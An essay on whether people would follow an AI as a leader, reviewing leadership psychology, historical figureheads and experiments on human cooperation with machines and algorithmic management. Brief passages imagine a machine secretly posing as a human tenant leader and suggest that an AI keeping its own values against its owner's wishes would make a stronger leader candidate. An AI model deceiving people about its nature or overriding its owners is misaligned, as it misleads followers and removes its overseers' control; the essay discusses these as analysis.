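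For most of the past 2.5 million years, humans and their ancestors lived in bands of perhaps 50 to 150. Members knew one another and, because most were relatives, had a genetic stake in one another's survival. The best hunters and warriors had more influence, but a leader who became overbearing could expect ridicule, disobedience, desertion or even death. Van Vugt and colleagues think that people still judge leaders with a psychology formed in those bands. A machine is very different from the leader such a psychology would favour, because it has no relatives in the group and its followers cannot banish it.

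They admit that histories of this kind risk being just-so stories, because their main assumptions are hard to verify. Even if the history is right, it doesn't follow that people can respond only to the kind of leader their ancestors had. Van Vugt and colleagues suggest that tall leaders were once better at breaking up fights. Prime ministers rarely need to do this, yet height still predicts who becomes a leader. People seem to respond to the cue even when it no longer indicates anything useful. A machine can imitate many cues, and Yasseri and colleagues note that people readily infer warmth, competence and authority from an AI system's name, voice or avatar.

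The rule for following can also be very simple. Van Vugt and colleagues point out that animals without complex minds, such as fish and insects, can follow by going after whichever one moves first. Biologists have used a replica fish to lead live sticklebacks around a tank. People are much harder to fool, but the example shows that a lookalike can trigger an evolved tendency to follow one's own kind.

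*Evolutionary leadership theory* (Van Vugt, 2026) describes a mismatch between the small ancestral groups in which following evolved and large modern ones. No one in those small groups followed a stranger who governed 300 million people, as Americans do today. If people can adapt to presidents, the small scale of ancestral life can't show that they will never adapt to machines, though it may mean that they won't enjoy being led by them. Being led by humans is often stressful too. Van Vugt and colleagues report that in most organisations 60 to 70 per cent of employees call their immediate boss the most stressful part of the job.

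People also want different things from leaders at different times. *The triad model of follower needs* (de Waal-Andrews and van Vugt, 2019) lists guidance in a shared direction, protection against threats, and fair settlement of disputes. An outsider may settle disputes better than an insider. In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, many Italian cities hired their chief magistrate, the podestà, from another city, usually for a year or less, partly because no local family would trust a member of a rival one. But he was still a man they could fine or imprison, so the practice shows only that a leader can come from outside the city.

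### What makes someone "one of us"

The claim that leaders must be "one of us" comes from social identity theory, which studies how people define themselves by the groups they belong to. Haslam, Reicher and Platow argue in *The New Psychology of Leadership* (2011) that successful leaders create and promote a shared sense of "us". Hogg argues in *A Social Identity Theory of Leadership* (2001) that the most "prototypical" member of a group gains influence over the rest. This is the member who best represents what distinguishes the group from its rivals, not necessarily the average one.

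One common measure of a member's prototypicality divides his average distance from the rival group by his average distance from the other members of his own. Suppose five trade unionists want pay rises of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 per cent, and their employer offers 1 per cent. The average member, who wants 6 per cent, is 5 points from the employer and an average of 1.5 points from his colleagues, so he scores about 3.3. The member who wants 7 per cent scores 6 divided by 1.75, or about 3.4, so he is slightly more prototypical. If the rival were instead a breakaway union demanding 11 per cent, the member who wants 5 per cent would score highest.

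A machine that argued for 7 per cent would score as well as the human who did, because the calculation uses only positions on pay. But the unionists would first have to count the machine as a member. Seaborn (2025), in *Social Identity in Human-Agent Interaction*, takes it as an axiom that no machine belongs to the category "human". That category doesn't usually help people choose between leaders, since all the candidates belong to it. It would matter once a machine was a candidate, and any human rival would have good reason to keep bringing it up.

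There is decent evidence that being seen as one of the group helps a leader. CEIBS's *Is the boss one of us?* found, in a study of 402 employees and their 90 leaders at eight companies in China, that leaders whose teams saw them as "one of them" were more effective. A leader's success may also lead followers to see the leader that way. Because all 90 leaders were human, the study can show that some human leaders do better than others, but not that a leader has to be human.

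Reicher, Haslam and Platow (2018), in *Shared social identity in leadership*, make a weaker claim than the argument requires: being "one of us" is one of several dimensions of leadership and not always the most important. Followers also want a leader to work for the group's interests and to achieve things the group values. A machine could do both without resembling its followers. However, people tend to reject leaders who treat their own group and a rival group alike, so a machine trained to be fair to everybody might make a poor party leader, even if it would make a good judge.

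A leader can also persuade people to see a likeness that isn't obvious. Reicher and colleagues give the example of Franklin Roosevelt, whose legs were paralysed by an illness. In the election of 1936, during the Great Depression, he presented America as a crippled country overcoming its paralysis, and himself as the man who understood its condition. Most voters did not share his disability, which his advisers had thought would disqualify him. He was also careful about being photographed in his wheelchair, so he seems to have used the likeness selectively. A machine would have much less basis for claiming a likeness. Reicher and colleagues stress that a group's history, monuments and existing beliefs limit what a leader can say about who "we" are, and no nation yet has a monument to a machine that governed it.

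### When people side with machines

People need very little reason to favour a group. Seaborn describes experiments from the early 1970s in which researchers randomly labelled people "over-estimators" or "under-estimators". People then gave more points to others with the same label. If a meaningless label can make someone "one of us", a shared body and a shared fate aren't necessary, at least for mild favouritism among humans.

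Some of this favouritism extends to robots. In *Our Robots, Our Team*, Fraune (2020) put 81 students into teams of two humans and two robots. The teams competed at guessing prices, and winners chose how loud a blast of noise each player would receive. The experimenter had told the students that the noise was about as unpleasant for robots as for humans. The students treated robots on their own team better than humans on the other team, but treated their human teammates best. *Empathy and Schadenfreude in Human–Robot Teams* reports four experiments in which people felt more empathy for their own team than for its opponents, and this bias was as strong towards robots as towards humans.

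Sparing a teammate some noise is a much smaller step than following its orders, but the experiments suggest that a machine's chances of being accepted as a leader depend on whom the group is opposing. A machine could count as an ally in a contest between two human groups, but it would belong to the other side in a dispute about how much power machines should have.

Seaborn also describes a less encouraging study, in which Złotowski and colleagues (2017) showed people robots doing various human jobs. The half who were told that the robots were autonomous and didn't have to obey human orders felt more negatively about robots in general. This is a serious difficulty for an artificial leader because, on the attribution test, a machine leads only if whoever controls it would let stand some decisions they disliked. The independence it needs to lead may therefore make people see it as a threat.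 Giving the machine a human face might not help, since in another study that Seaborn cites, people who knew they were looking at machines found the most humanlike ones the most threatening.

### Could a machine be an authentic leader?

Another defence is that followers want leaders who mean what they say, and that a machine can't mean anything. Noponen, Auvinen and Sajasalo (2023) examine this in *The Search for Authenticity in Artificial-Intelligence-Enhanced Leadership*, using a theory in which authentic leaders are self-aware, weigh evidence fairly, are open with followers, and act on their own values.

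They argue that a machine could be surprisingly authentic if its goals take the place of beliefs. A manager who dislikes her company's policy has to hide her views or quarrel with her employer, while software that pursues the goals it was given is never insincere. By this standard, the system that assigns rides to Uber drivers is authentic. Noponen and colleagues imagine a driver called Sam, basing her story on research into real drivers' experiences. A passenger harasses her, and after 40 minutes on hold she gets a scripted answer. The system is designed to maximise rides and revenue, so her fear has no effect on it.

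Few people would call Sam's app an authentic leader, which suggests that acting consistently with one's goals isn't enough. The goals also have to be the leader's own, and Uber chose the app's goals. An AI system that kept to its own values even when its owner preferred otherwise would be a better candidate.

Noponen and colleagues think that self-awareness is the part of authenticity that fits a machine worst, and conclude that AI can assist human leaders but not replace them in the foreseeable future. Some of their reasons are weaker now. They cite game-playing programs that could beat champions when playing one army but would do worse than a novice with another, but language models can now handle a great variety of unfamiliar tasks. Their doubt about whether a machine is aware of anything doesn't depend on what it can do, and newer models haven't resolved that doubt.

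Other writers base the objection on feeling. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the business scholar David De Cremer said that AI could take over many managerial functions but would never have "a soul". A 2025 article in HKUST Business Review argues that workers won't see an AI boss as benevolent, however well it imitates kindness, as long as they know that it is an AI and has no feelings behind the words. The same words could seem kind to workers who mistakenly thought a human had written them. The article's reasoning therefore supports the view that leaders must seem to have feelings, rather than the stronger view that they must have them. People can't directly observe a human leader's feelings either, and many politicians have probably faked their concern for decades.

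### Leaders whom nobody could meet

Many leaders in history were not living people whom followers could meet. One of the most famous was the oracle at Delphi. Greek cities sent envoys there to ask the god Apollo about wars and new colonies, and a priestess gave his replies. According to Herodotus, the Athenians asked what to do about the Persian invasion of 480 BC and were told that a "wooden wall" would save them. Some thought this meant the old barricade around the Acropolis, the city's citadel. The politician Themistocles argued that it meant the fleet, and the assembly voted to fight at sea. People had supplied the ambiguous phrase, interpreted it and voted on what to do, although the Athenians believed they were obeying a god. Herodotus also describes a Spartan king who got a favourable answer by having the priestess bribed.

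The Azande of central Africa used an oracle that left less room for interpretation. The anthropologist Edward Evans-Pritchard, who lived among them in the 1920s, described how they put a question to a poison, gave the poison to a chicken, and took the bird's death or survival as the answer. They consulted the oracle about journeys, marriages and accusations of witchcraft. He ran his own household by its answers and found this as satisfactory as any other way he knew. If nobody rigged the dose, no human chose the answer. But people still decided what to ask, and the poisoned chicken settled the matter much as a coin toss would, not as an agent.

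A leader can also stay in office after death. Kim Il-sung, the founder of North Korea, died in 1994, and the constitution of 1998 declared him the country's eternal president. Officials have invoked his authority ever since, but the decisions have come from his son, Kim Jong-il, who governed under other titles, and then from his grandson. Kim Il-sung no longer had a body to risk or a future to share with others, but his name still helped make the orders of living men acceptable.

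Ned Ludd probably never existed. In 1811 and 1812, English textile workers broke machines they blamed for low wages and lost work, and sent employers threatening letters signed "General Ludd" or "Ned Ludd". Small local groups chose which workshops to attack and when. The shared name made scattered bands look like one army, and the government couldn't arrest him because he didn't exist. Some of the machine-breakers wrote his letters, so many of them must have known he was invented, but they could still use his name to coordinate.

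Satoshi Nakamoto is the name on the 2008 paper that proposed Bitcoin, and nobody has conclusively identified who used it. Satoshi wrote the first software, fixed the maximum number of coins at 21 million, and had left the project by 2011. Satoshi must have been a person or a group of people, since no program could have done this work in 2008. Developers, users, and the owners of the computers that run the network made the later decisions. When they split over the network's capacity in 2017, people on both sides appealed to what Satoshi had wanted.

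In a more sinister case, one or more anonymous people began posting cryptic messages online in October 2017 as "Q", who claimed to be an American official with secret knowledge of a war against a conspiracy of child abusers. Followers decoded the messages for one another, and popular interpreters shaped much of what the movement believed. Some followers joined the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. They had never seen Q's face, and they could know only what Q told them about the risks Q faced or what happened to Q.

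These cases are strong evidence that followers don't need a living human in front of them, but they don't show that a non-human can lead. The Azande were following chance, which isn't an agent. In the other cases, people made the decisions or wrote or interpreted the messages, so followers were obeying human judgement attributed to another source. Most followers also pictured someone with a mind like their own. The Greeks imagined gods who were jealous and took sides, and the Luddites gave Ned Ludd a rank and a signature.

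### States and companies

States and companies are harder to dismiss, because they can reach decisions that none of their members favours. Christian List and Philip Pettit build their book *Group Agency* (2011) around such cases. Suppose a cabinet of three ministers has agreed to bomb a missile site only if the site is a threat, the attack would destroy it, and the enemy wouldn't retaliate.

| | Is it a threat? | Would the attack work? | Would there be no retaliation? | Should we attack? |
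|---|---|---|---|---|
| First minister | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second minister | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third minister | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the ministers vote on whether to attack, they unanimously refuse, but if they vote on the three conditions and act on the results, each condition passes by two votes to one and the bombers take off. List and Pettit conclude that a well-organised group can be an agent with its own judgements, which one can't infer from its members' judgements on the same question. On that view, the pilots who obey the cabinet are following an agent that isn't human.

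In *The Handover* (2023), David Runciman compares modern states and corporations to artificial intelligence and argues that people handed power to artificial agents centuries ago. Thomas Hobbes called the state an artificial man in 1651. A state has no body and can outlive all its citizens, and millions of people have died for their states.

If a state counts as a non-human leader, the conclusion that only humans can lead on a large scale is false. But it doesn't follow that people would accept a machine. Humans made every judgement in the cabinet's decision, and any two of the ministers could have called off the attack when they saw what the procedure was leading to. A state's fate is also tied to that of its people, who suffer when it loses a war. And states rarely ask for loyalty without showing people a king, a president or at least a portrait. An AI system might make a decision with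 no human judgement in it, which no state or company has ever done.

### A trusted leader turns out to be a machine

There is no clear historical case of a non-human mind leading people, but we can imagine one. Suppose a woman called Marta leads a movement of 100,000 tenants for ten years. She appears only on screens, remembers members' names, has kept her promises, and has won the tenants lower rents. Then a newspaper proves that Marta has always been a machine, and that no human told it what to do.

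For ten years the tenants followed a machine they believed was human. If this is possible, being human contributes nothing to leadership beyond what followers' belief that the leader is human contributes. The story can't prove that it is possible, because it assumes that a machine could do the job for ten years. It does separate being human from being believed to be human, which always go together in ordinary leaders.

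If most of the tenants left after the newspaper story, it would be hard to tell whether they left because Marta was a machine or because she had lied to them. Human impostors provoke the same reaction. Enric Marco led a Spanish association of concentration camp survivors until 2005, when a historian showed that he had never been a prisoner in the camp he described. He lost the post, although he had been an energetic and moving speaker. He had not shared the members' fate, but he was able to lead them while they believed he had.

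Lying about being human may do harm of its own. *AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024) cites a study in which people accepted an AI teammate's decisions less often when the researchers had passed it off as human. Finding out whether the tenants objected to machines or to deceit would require comparing Marta with a machine that had been open about being one from the first day.

The tenants would also have practical reasons to reconsider. Suppose Marta had announced a hunger strike in her fourth year, and thousands of people had risked eviction because they thought she was risking her life. A machine doesn't get hungry, so the strike would have been no evidence of her commitment. Her ten-year record would still be evidence that she keeps promises. Some tenants might also doubt the newspaper's claim that no human had been giving the instructions, and leave for that reason alone.

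Tenants who would happily stay with Marta might still leave if they expected most of the others to leave. An observer might then conclude that people refuse to follow machines, even though most of the tenants had been willing to.

### A benevolent alien general

Suppose a six-legged alien offers to command the defence of a besieged city. It is a brilliant strategist and wishes the inhabitants well. It eats, gets tired, can be killed by a shell, and has no way home. Nobody thinks it is human, so if the soldiers followed it, that would show that a leader doesn't have to be human or be thought human.

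Soldiers would probably follow a non-human commander after it had won a few battles, though this is a guess, and poor evidence of what frightened soldiers would do. Armies have accepted unlikely commanders before. In 1810 the Swedes chose Jean-Baptiste Bernadotte, one of Napoleon's marshals, as heir to their throne. He never properly learned Swedish, but three years later he led Swedish troops against Napoleon. Bernadotte was human and a fellow European, but the Swedes wanted a successful soldier and were willing to overlook a lot to get one.

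The example of the alien general becomes more interesting as the alien shares less with its troops. Suppose it commands from a spaceship that no shell can reach. Some soldiers would resent this, though human generals have often commanded from safe places. Suppose next that its planet keeps a copy of its mind, so that if it died it would lose only a few weeks of memory. Soldiers would then be much less impressed to see it in the trenches. Finally, suppose its home government can rewrite its aims by radio overnight. A sensible soldier would worry about this more than about the alien's six legs, because the general's aims might have changed since it gave its last orders.

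The alien that can be copied and rewritten closely resembles the AI systems companies now build. But it was just as alien when the soldiers had good reason to follow it. Only its exposure to danger and its independence changed, and designers could in principle give a machine more of both. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* points out that programmers can give an AI system a stake in an outcome by making it seek that outcome. A machine defending the city would have a stake closer to the soldiers' own if it ran only on computers inside the walls. The soldiers would then need to check that nobody had kept a copy elsewhere, which is much harder than checking that a general is in the trench.

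## Whether people follow a machine as they follow a human

*Leadership, cheap talk and really cheap talk* (Levy, Padgitt et al., 2011) reports an experiment using a public goods game, which measures how much money people will give up for the good of a group. The same advice came from a human leader and from a computer, but only the human's advice changed what people did.

In a typical version, each of four players has 20 tokens and can keep them or put them into a common fund. Every token in the fund pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so it is worth 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the person who gave it. If everyone gives everything, each player ends up with 32. If one player keeps his 20 tokens while the other three give all of theirs, he ends up with 44 and the others with 24 each.

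A leader has a harder job in a public goods game than in the minimum-effort game, where a player who expects everyone else to choose 7 earns most by choosing 7 too. In a public goods game, a player earns most by giving nothing, whatever the leader suggests or the others do. A suggestion can work only if people care about what they ought to give or want to match what others give.

The leaders in the 2011 experiment could only suggest how much to contribute. Human leaders' suggestions influenced contributions whether the group had elected the leader or the experimenters had picked one at random, but identical suggestions from a computer had no effect. Followers treated a human leader's suggestion as an upper limit, so a leader who asked for too little could hold the group back.

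Levy and colleagues took this as support for the view that human leaders are "uniquely able" to establish norms that benefit a group. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one kind of computer. Although computers of that time couldn't hold a conversation, answer an objection or give reasons, the human leaders didn't succeed through better arguments, because they sent the same suggestions as the computer. Perhaps people took a human's suggestion as a sign of what other people would approve of, and had no reason to take the computer's that way. A human leader can also set an example, which a computer with no tokens of its own can't do. In a later experiment by the same team, Houser and colleagues found that members' contributions became more alike when they could easily see what the leader did.

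### When the machine gives better advice

Sandra Peart, one of the economists who designed the 2011 experiment, asked on a University of Richmond blog in 2018 what would happen if the machine's recommendation were better than the human's. In the experiment the two recommendations were identical, so people who ignored the computer were not passing up better advice than a human leader would have given. Real groups would probably turn to a machine because they expected it to make better decisions.

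A machine's greater skill doesn't guarantee a better result for the group. Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025), in *Super Mario Meets AI*, put automated co-workers into teams playing a Nintendo Switch game. The AI was better at the task than people, but teams that received it did worse. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, add that coordination failures rose in those teams, while trust and effort fell. The AI was a teammate, not a leader, but a leader depends even more on other people's effort.

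Newer AI advice has some influence. Atella-Suri and Kube describe an experiment by Jobu Babin and Chauhan (2026) in which advice from generative AI increased contributions to a public good. Human advice appealed more to social norms and appeared to work better. Investors in Cooper and colleagues' experiment also followed automated advisors most of the time, though less often than human ones.

The task probably explains part of the difference between these results and the 2011 one. Advice helped the investors coordinate, whatever its source. But players in a public goods game need a reason to give money away, and an unexplained number from a computer is a weak reason.

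### When people know that it is a machine

People often accept a machine's decisions until they learn that a machine made them. *AI Leadership* (2025) reports two online experiments, with 304 and 301 participants, on decisions in leadership scenarios. Leaders preferred the AI's decisions when they didn't know the source, but favoured human leaders when they did.

Atella-Suri and Kube cite two behavioural studies in which people cooperated less when they knew they were dealing with a machine. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) found that bots got more cooperation from people than other people did, but lost this advantage once participants knew they were dealing with bots. Dvorak and colleagues (2025) let an AI take over one player's decisions in several two-player games. Trust, cooperation and coordination fell when the other player knew this, but not when the other player was unsure whether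 they faced a human or an AI. A machine that openly led a large group would face the less favourable condition, since people would know it was a machine.

Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, isolated the effect of being labelled an AI by having humans play every part. Their 2,234 participants bargained in groups of three over how to divide 12 points. A division took effect once at least two players had agreed on it for ten seconds, so two players could share everything and leave the third with nothing. The screen marked each opponent as human or AI, and players didn't know their own label.

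In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18 per cent less than those with the human label. Players with the human label who faced one opponent of each kind opened by offering the "human" 3.3 points on average and the "AI" 2.4. Players with the AI label were part of the final deal in 83.5 per cent of rounds, compared with 88.2 per cent for players with the human label, but most of the earnings gap came from the worse terms they got in deals that included them.

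The gap was nearly twice as large when two of the three players were labeled human as when two were labeled AI. It showed little sign of narrowing over ten rounds with the same partners. Describing the AI as a human's delegate rather than an independent agent also made little difference. An AI trying to build a coalition among people would probably start each negotiation at a disadvantage, and so would a politician who sent an AI to bargain for her.

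In Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, labelling a programmed player on screen as human or AI had no detectable effect on contributions to a public goods game. The 236 participants played in groups of three humans and one programmed player, and each player received 100 tokens a round. Under both labels, average contributions started at about 40 to 50 tokens and declined to between 30 and 40 over ten rounds. Mutzner and colleagues could rule out an effect of more than 5 tokens in either direction.

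But players saw only the group's total contribution, not what each member gave. The programmed player contributed everything in some groups and nothing in others, yet this made no significant difference to the humans' contributions. People who didn't react to whether a teammate was generous or a freeloader had little reason to react to its label. People in the bargaining experiment, by contrast, chose whom to make a deal with and could see every offer. A leader is the most visible member of a group, so that experiment is the better guide to how people would treat a machine in that role.

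The number of humans in the group may matter too. Mutzner and colleagues compare their result with Makovi and colleagues (2025), who found that people cooperated less when they believed all their partners were machines. Letting players punish one another narrowed the gap, but only a combination of rewards and punishments closed it. A machine leading a group of humans might benefit from the members' sense of obligation to one another, even if they felt none towards the machine.

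### What people expect of others who may use AI

A person who has no objection to machines may still hold back if he thinks other people will. Atella-Suri and Kube tested something close to this in April 2026, with 241 participants recruited through the University of Bonn. They played a public goods game and then a version of the minimum-effort game in groups of four. In the second game, each person divided 20 hours between a private project and a joint one. The main comparison covered only people who weren't allowed to use AI. Half of them knew that no one in their group was allowed to use it, and the other half knew that some of the others might be.

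The mere possibility that others were using AI lowered average contributions in the public goods game by 22 per cent, from 9.53 tokens to 7.39. It lowered effort in the second game by 18 per cent, from 12.62 hours to 10.4. Atella-Suri and Kube had predicted that effort in the second game would rise, because a sensible adviser ought to see that everyone gains from high effort.

About 85 per cent of people matched their effort to that of the least willing member, whether or not the others might be using AI. But people who thought the others might consult AI expected them to put in 9.4 hours, compared with 11.4 under a full ban on AI, and felt less close to them.

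Small doubts about the other players matter a good deal under these payoffs. A player who puts all 20 hours into the joint project earns 32 coins if the other three do the same, but nothing if any of them puts in no time. If he keeps all his hours for himself, he earns 20 coins. If he expects each of the others to put in either everything or nothing, the joint project is worth the risk only when he thinks each of them is at least about 85 per cent likely to join.

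The pessimism may have been partly justified. Atella-Suri and Kube put the same problem to two chatbots, 100 times each. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended giving the joint project no hours in 81 cases, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended giving it all 20 hours in 95. A group whose members all consulted Gemini would probably have done very well, but a single member who consulted ChatGPT could have ruined the group's result. A single machine that advised everyone publicly would avoid this problem, because each member would know what advice the others had received.

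Besides distrust of AI, resentment could explain the result. The participants couldn't use AI themselves but suspected that some of the others could, and resenting this unequal treatment would also make them feel less close to the rest of the group.

A public message from a leader might reduce the doubt. In *Coordination and Leadership*, Bigoni and Paoli (2023) designed an experiment to test whether it matters who wrote the message. A leader writes to four followers, urging them to choose the highest effort in a single round of a minimum-effort game. She then sees a message ChatGPT wrote for the same purpose and chooses which of the two to send. The followers know who wrote the message they receive. Before revealing the result, the experimenters ask each follower how many of the other three will choose the highest effort. The answers would show whether an AI's message weakens people's confidence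 in one another, as well as in the machine.

The registration sets out this plan but reports no results. With 132 followers planned for each kind of message, the experiment should detect a fall in effort of about a third of a standard deviation. A smaller fall could go undetected and still do harm, since one reluctant follower is enough to lower the whole group's earnings. A human leader chooses the text in either case, so followers who obey ChatGPT's words may be following her. The design is therefore a more direct test of whether a leader can delegate her speech to a machine than of whether a machine can lead.

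### Ratings of imagined leaders

Many studies ask people to rate a machine leader without giving them one to follow. Gordon (2026), in *Understanding the Nuances of How Followers Perceive AI Leadership*, did this with 281 American undergraduates in one study and 420 in another. Each student imagined working at a marketing firm under a human, an AI or a human who used AI. The students rated, from 1 to 7, how effective the supervisor would be in a conflict among the staff, which called for personal support, and in a data breach, which called for dividing up the work and tracking it.

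| Situation | Human leader | AI leader |
|---|---|---|
| Staff conflict, first study | 5.02 | 4.30 |
| Data breach, first study | 4.79 | 4.65 |
| Staff conflict, second study | 4.46 | 3.90 |
| Data breach, second study | 4.60 | 4.49 |

Students thought AI leaders were better at organising tasks than at supporting people, but they didn't necessarily prefer an AI for organising tasks. The human leader scored slightly higher in the data breach too, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

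The students in the first study had read that the human leader cared about employees and that the AI leader concentrated on tasks and data, so they may have been partly repeating this when they rated the human higher for handling a conflict. The second study left out these descriptions. The gap in ratings for handling staff conflict shrank only a little, but the gap in trust was no longer statistically significant. Many students in the second study also appear, from the reported statistics, to have misidentified the kind of leader they had, which would make any real differences look smaller.

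In the second study, trust depended far more on whether leaders explained their decisions than on whether they were human. Leaders who did so scored 4.9 for trust, compared with 3.3 for those who didn't. But explanations raised trust in an AI leader only about half as much as in a human one. Gordon suggests that people may treat a machine's explanation as information and a human's as a sign of consideration. If so, an AI that publishes its reasons will earn less trust than a human leader who does the same.

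None of these students had to act on their leader's decisions. A person can rate a supervisor 4 out of 7 and still do what the supervisor asks every day, as many people with human bosses do, and someone who rates an imaginary AI highly might refuse its first unpleasant request.

### Machines that have steered people

In an apparent emergency, a robot influenced people more than such ratings might suggest. Robinette and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide people to a room. The researchers then set off a fire alarm and filled the area with artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot's directions, although it had just guided half of them badly. The experiment had no human guide for comparison, and each person decided without a crowd to watch. Still, it suggests that people will readily follow a machine when they are in a hurry and have no plan of their own.

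Machines can also help a group without giving anyone orders. Atella-Suri and Kube mention an experiment by Shirado and Christakis (2017), in which each member of a network had to choose a colour different from their neighbours'. People often settled on colours that suited their immediate neighbours but made a complete solution impossible. Bots in central positions, which occasionally chose at random, disrupted these arrangements and helped the whole network reach a solution, although nobody took the bots' choices as a guide.

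McKee and colleagues (2023) gave a machine a role closer to leadership. People played a cooperation game on a network, and an AI planner recommended which of them should form or break connections. By the end, about 78 per cent were cooperating, compared with 43 per cent in networks that stayed fixed. The planner encouraged people who refused to cooperate to move into small, highly cooperative neighbourhoods, rather than isolating them. No human planner did the same job, so the experiment doesn't show whether the players would have responded better to a person.

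*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied groups in which AI agents had no special role. In each of 40 rounds, the 24 members of a group split into random pairs and described the same abstract shape. They then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. Over time, groups tended to settle on a common way of describing the shape. The researchers varied how many members were AI agents and measured agreement at the end by how close the descriptions were in meaning.

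| Humans | AI agents | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 21 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 18 | 0.73 |

Three agents among 21 humans tended to adopt the humans' way of speaking and helped the group to agree. With 8 or 12 agents, neither side fully adapted to the other. With 18, the humans moved towards the agents' way of speaking. Groups led by humans described a shape as something like a sitting rabbit, while groups led by agents described it as a set of triangles and squares.

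The agents had influence because they started with similar descriptions and changed them less than the humans did. When Chen and colleagues instructed the eight agents to keep to their own descriptions, the group's agreement fell by about 10 per cent, but the agents had more influence on the ideas that survived. When the researchers used a weaker model, which couldn't keep its descriptions consistent from round to round, the humans agreed among themselves more easily and the agents had less influence.

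Players didn't know who their partners were, but afterwards the researchers showed them some of their exchanges and asked them to guess. In groups with up to 12 agents, people were less willing to adopt a description if they thought it came from an AI. In the group with 18 agents, they were more willing to adopt a description if they thought it came from an AI, although they agreed less with the final description than people in the group with three agents did. They seem to have adopted the agents' language because it had become the normal way to speak, not because they liked it. Only six humans played in the 18-agent group, so this is weak evidence about people in general.

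For Simon, part of accepting authority is acting on a choice without thinking it the best one. But nobody in these groups accepted an agent's right to choose, and no single agent chose for the group. The agents produced a convention much as many newcomers might change the slang in a school. An AI system running as thousands of similar copies could shape what a population takes for granted in this way, without anyone regarding it as a leader.

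### How machines coordinate with one another

Similarity among group members helps when they all have to do the same thing, but it can hurt when they need to do different things. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared groups of language models with human groups of 2 to 17 people. Each player picked a number, and the group had to make the numbers add up to a hidden target within 15 rounds. The players couldn't talk. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low, and in some games by how much.

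Suppose three players' numbers add up to 45 and the target is 60. The players learn that their total is 15 too low. If each adds 15, the total jumps to 90. If each then subtracts the new error of 30, it falls to zero. They would hit the target at once if one player corrected the whole error and the other two did nothing, but they have no way to agree on who that should be.

Human groups handled this by being cautious. On average they corrected about 77 per cent of the error, while the language models corrected about 139 per cent and overshot. In games with exact feedback, about a fifth of the players in the largest human groups kept the same number throughout, which left fewer people to coordinate. No language model did this. Human groups also got faster over successive games, while most of the models improved little.

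When players learned only the direction of the error, small groups of DeepSeek-V3.1 did better than small human groups, needing an average of 6.7 rounds compared with 9.3. All the models tested were well behind the best ones available by late 2026. Further training made one model more likely to keep the same number, so overreaction isn't a permanent defect of language models.

A machine leader could avoid much of this difficulty by deciding centrally. If one copy directs the evacuation of a city, it can assign each district a different road. If a separate copy directs each district's evacuation and they all detect that the northern road is empty, they may all send their residents there. The evacuation would then fail even though the residents followed their instructions.

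### From 24 people to a million

A machine seems to influence people least when they know it is a machine, can single it out and lose money by complying, and most when they need a common signal or have no better guide. But the largest group in any of these experiments had 24 members, and small differences between human and machine leaders could matter much more in a large population.

Suppose again that a job needs nine people in every ten, and that 92 per cent of people would follow a human leader but only 88 per cent would follow a machine. In groups of ten, the human would succeed about 81 per cent of the time and the machine about 66 per cent. An experiment with a few dozen groups would probably miss that difference. In groups of 1,000, the human would hardly ever fail, but the machine would succeed only about 3 per cent of the time. If the job needed only seven people in ten, both would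 almost always succeed. We therefore can't predict much about large groups from a gap measured in a laboratory unless we also know what share of people the task requires.

These sums assume that people decide independently. In a real city, people would watch their neighbours, so a few early followers might bring the rest along, or a few early refusals might put everyone off. Groups of three or four strangers can't show which is more likely.

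Like the student leaders in the earlier coordination experiments, these machines lacked the advantages of an established leader. A machine that had managed a city's floods well for twenty years would start from a stronger position, but people might have to make much larger sacrifices to follow it. Except with Robinette's robot, which led people through smoke, participants in these experiments risked little more than a few pounds or euros by following the machine.

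## Machines that manage people at work

The groups in the laboratory experiments were small, but companies already use software to direct millions of people. Uber reported more than eight million drivers and couriers in 2025, and the Chinese delivery company Meituan said that more than seven million couriers had earned money through it in 2023. By comparison, China's army, the largest in the world, has about two million soldiers. This comparison overstates the platforms' scale, because many of their workers put in only a few hours a week.

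*AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) describes algorithmic management as using software to do some or all of a human manager's tasks. It cites surveys that put adoption at 90 per cent in the United States and 79 per cent across European countries. Those figures include firms that automate only part of a manager's job, such as drawing up rotas.

### How a platform directs its drivers

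When a passenger requests a trip, the platform's software estimates how long it will take, sets the fare and the driver's share, and offers the trip to a driver, who usually has a few seconds to accept. The software tracks the journey through the driver's phone, then asks the passenger for a rating. Drivers with low ratings can lose bonuses or their accounts. The People Space's *When the boss is an app* notes that workers rarely have a human to contact about these decisions, and that some come to attribute human traits to the app.

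Matching drivers to passengers takes coordination. Suppose driver A is two minutes from the first passenger and three from the second, while driver B is four minutes from the first and ten from the second. If A takes the nearer passenger, B has to take the other, and the passengers wait a total of 12 minutes. If A takes the second passenger and B the first, the total is seven minutes. Neither driver could work this out alone, because neither knows where the other is.

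Most of this is company policy under the attribution test, carried out by a machine, because the firm would overrule any decision it disliked. The firm decided that short waits matter, and it set its share of the fare and the minimum driver rating. If it wanted more cars at the airport, its engineers could change the software and drivers would get different offers the next day. The machine has a choice only where the firm has no preference, such as which driver goes to which passenger.

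Software that learns from data can end up deciding more than its owner intended. Suppose a pricing system finds that drivers accept lower pay at the end of a long shift, and starts offering them less. Until someone at the firm notices, the system is setting those drivers' pay without the firm's knowledge. But it is still pursuing the profit target that the firm gave it.

There is also little reason to call the drivers followers. Driver A takes the second passenger for the fare, and she would decline if a rival app offered more.

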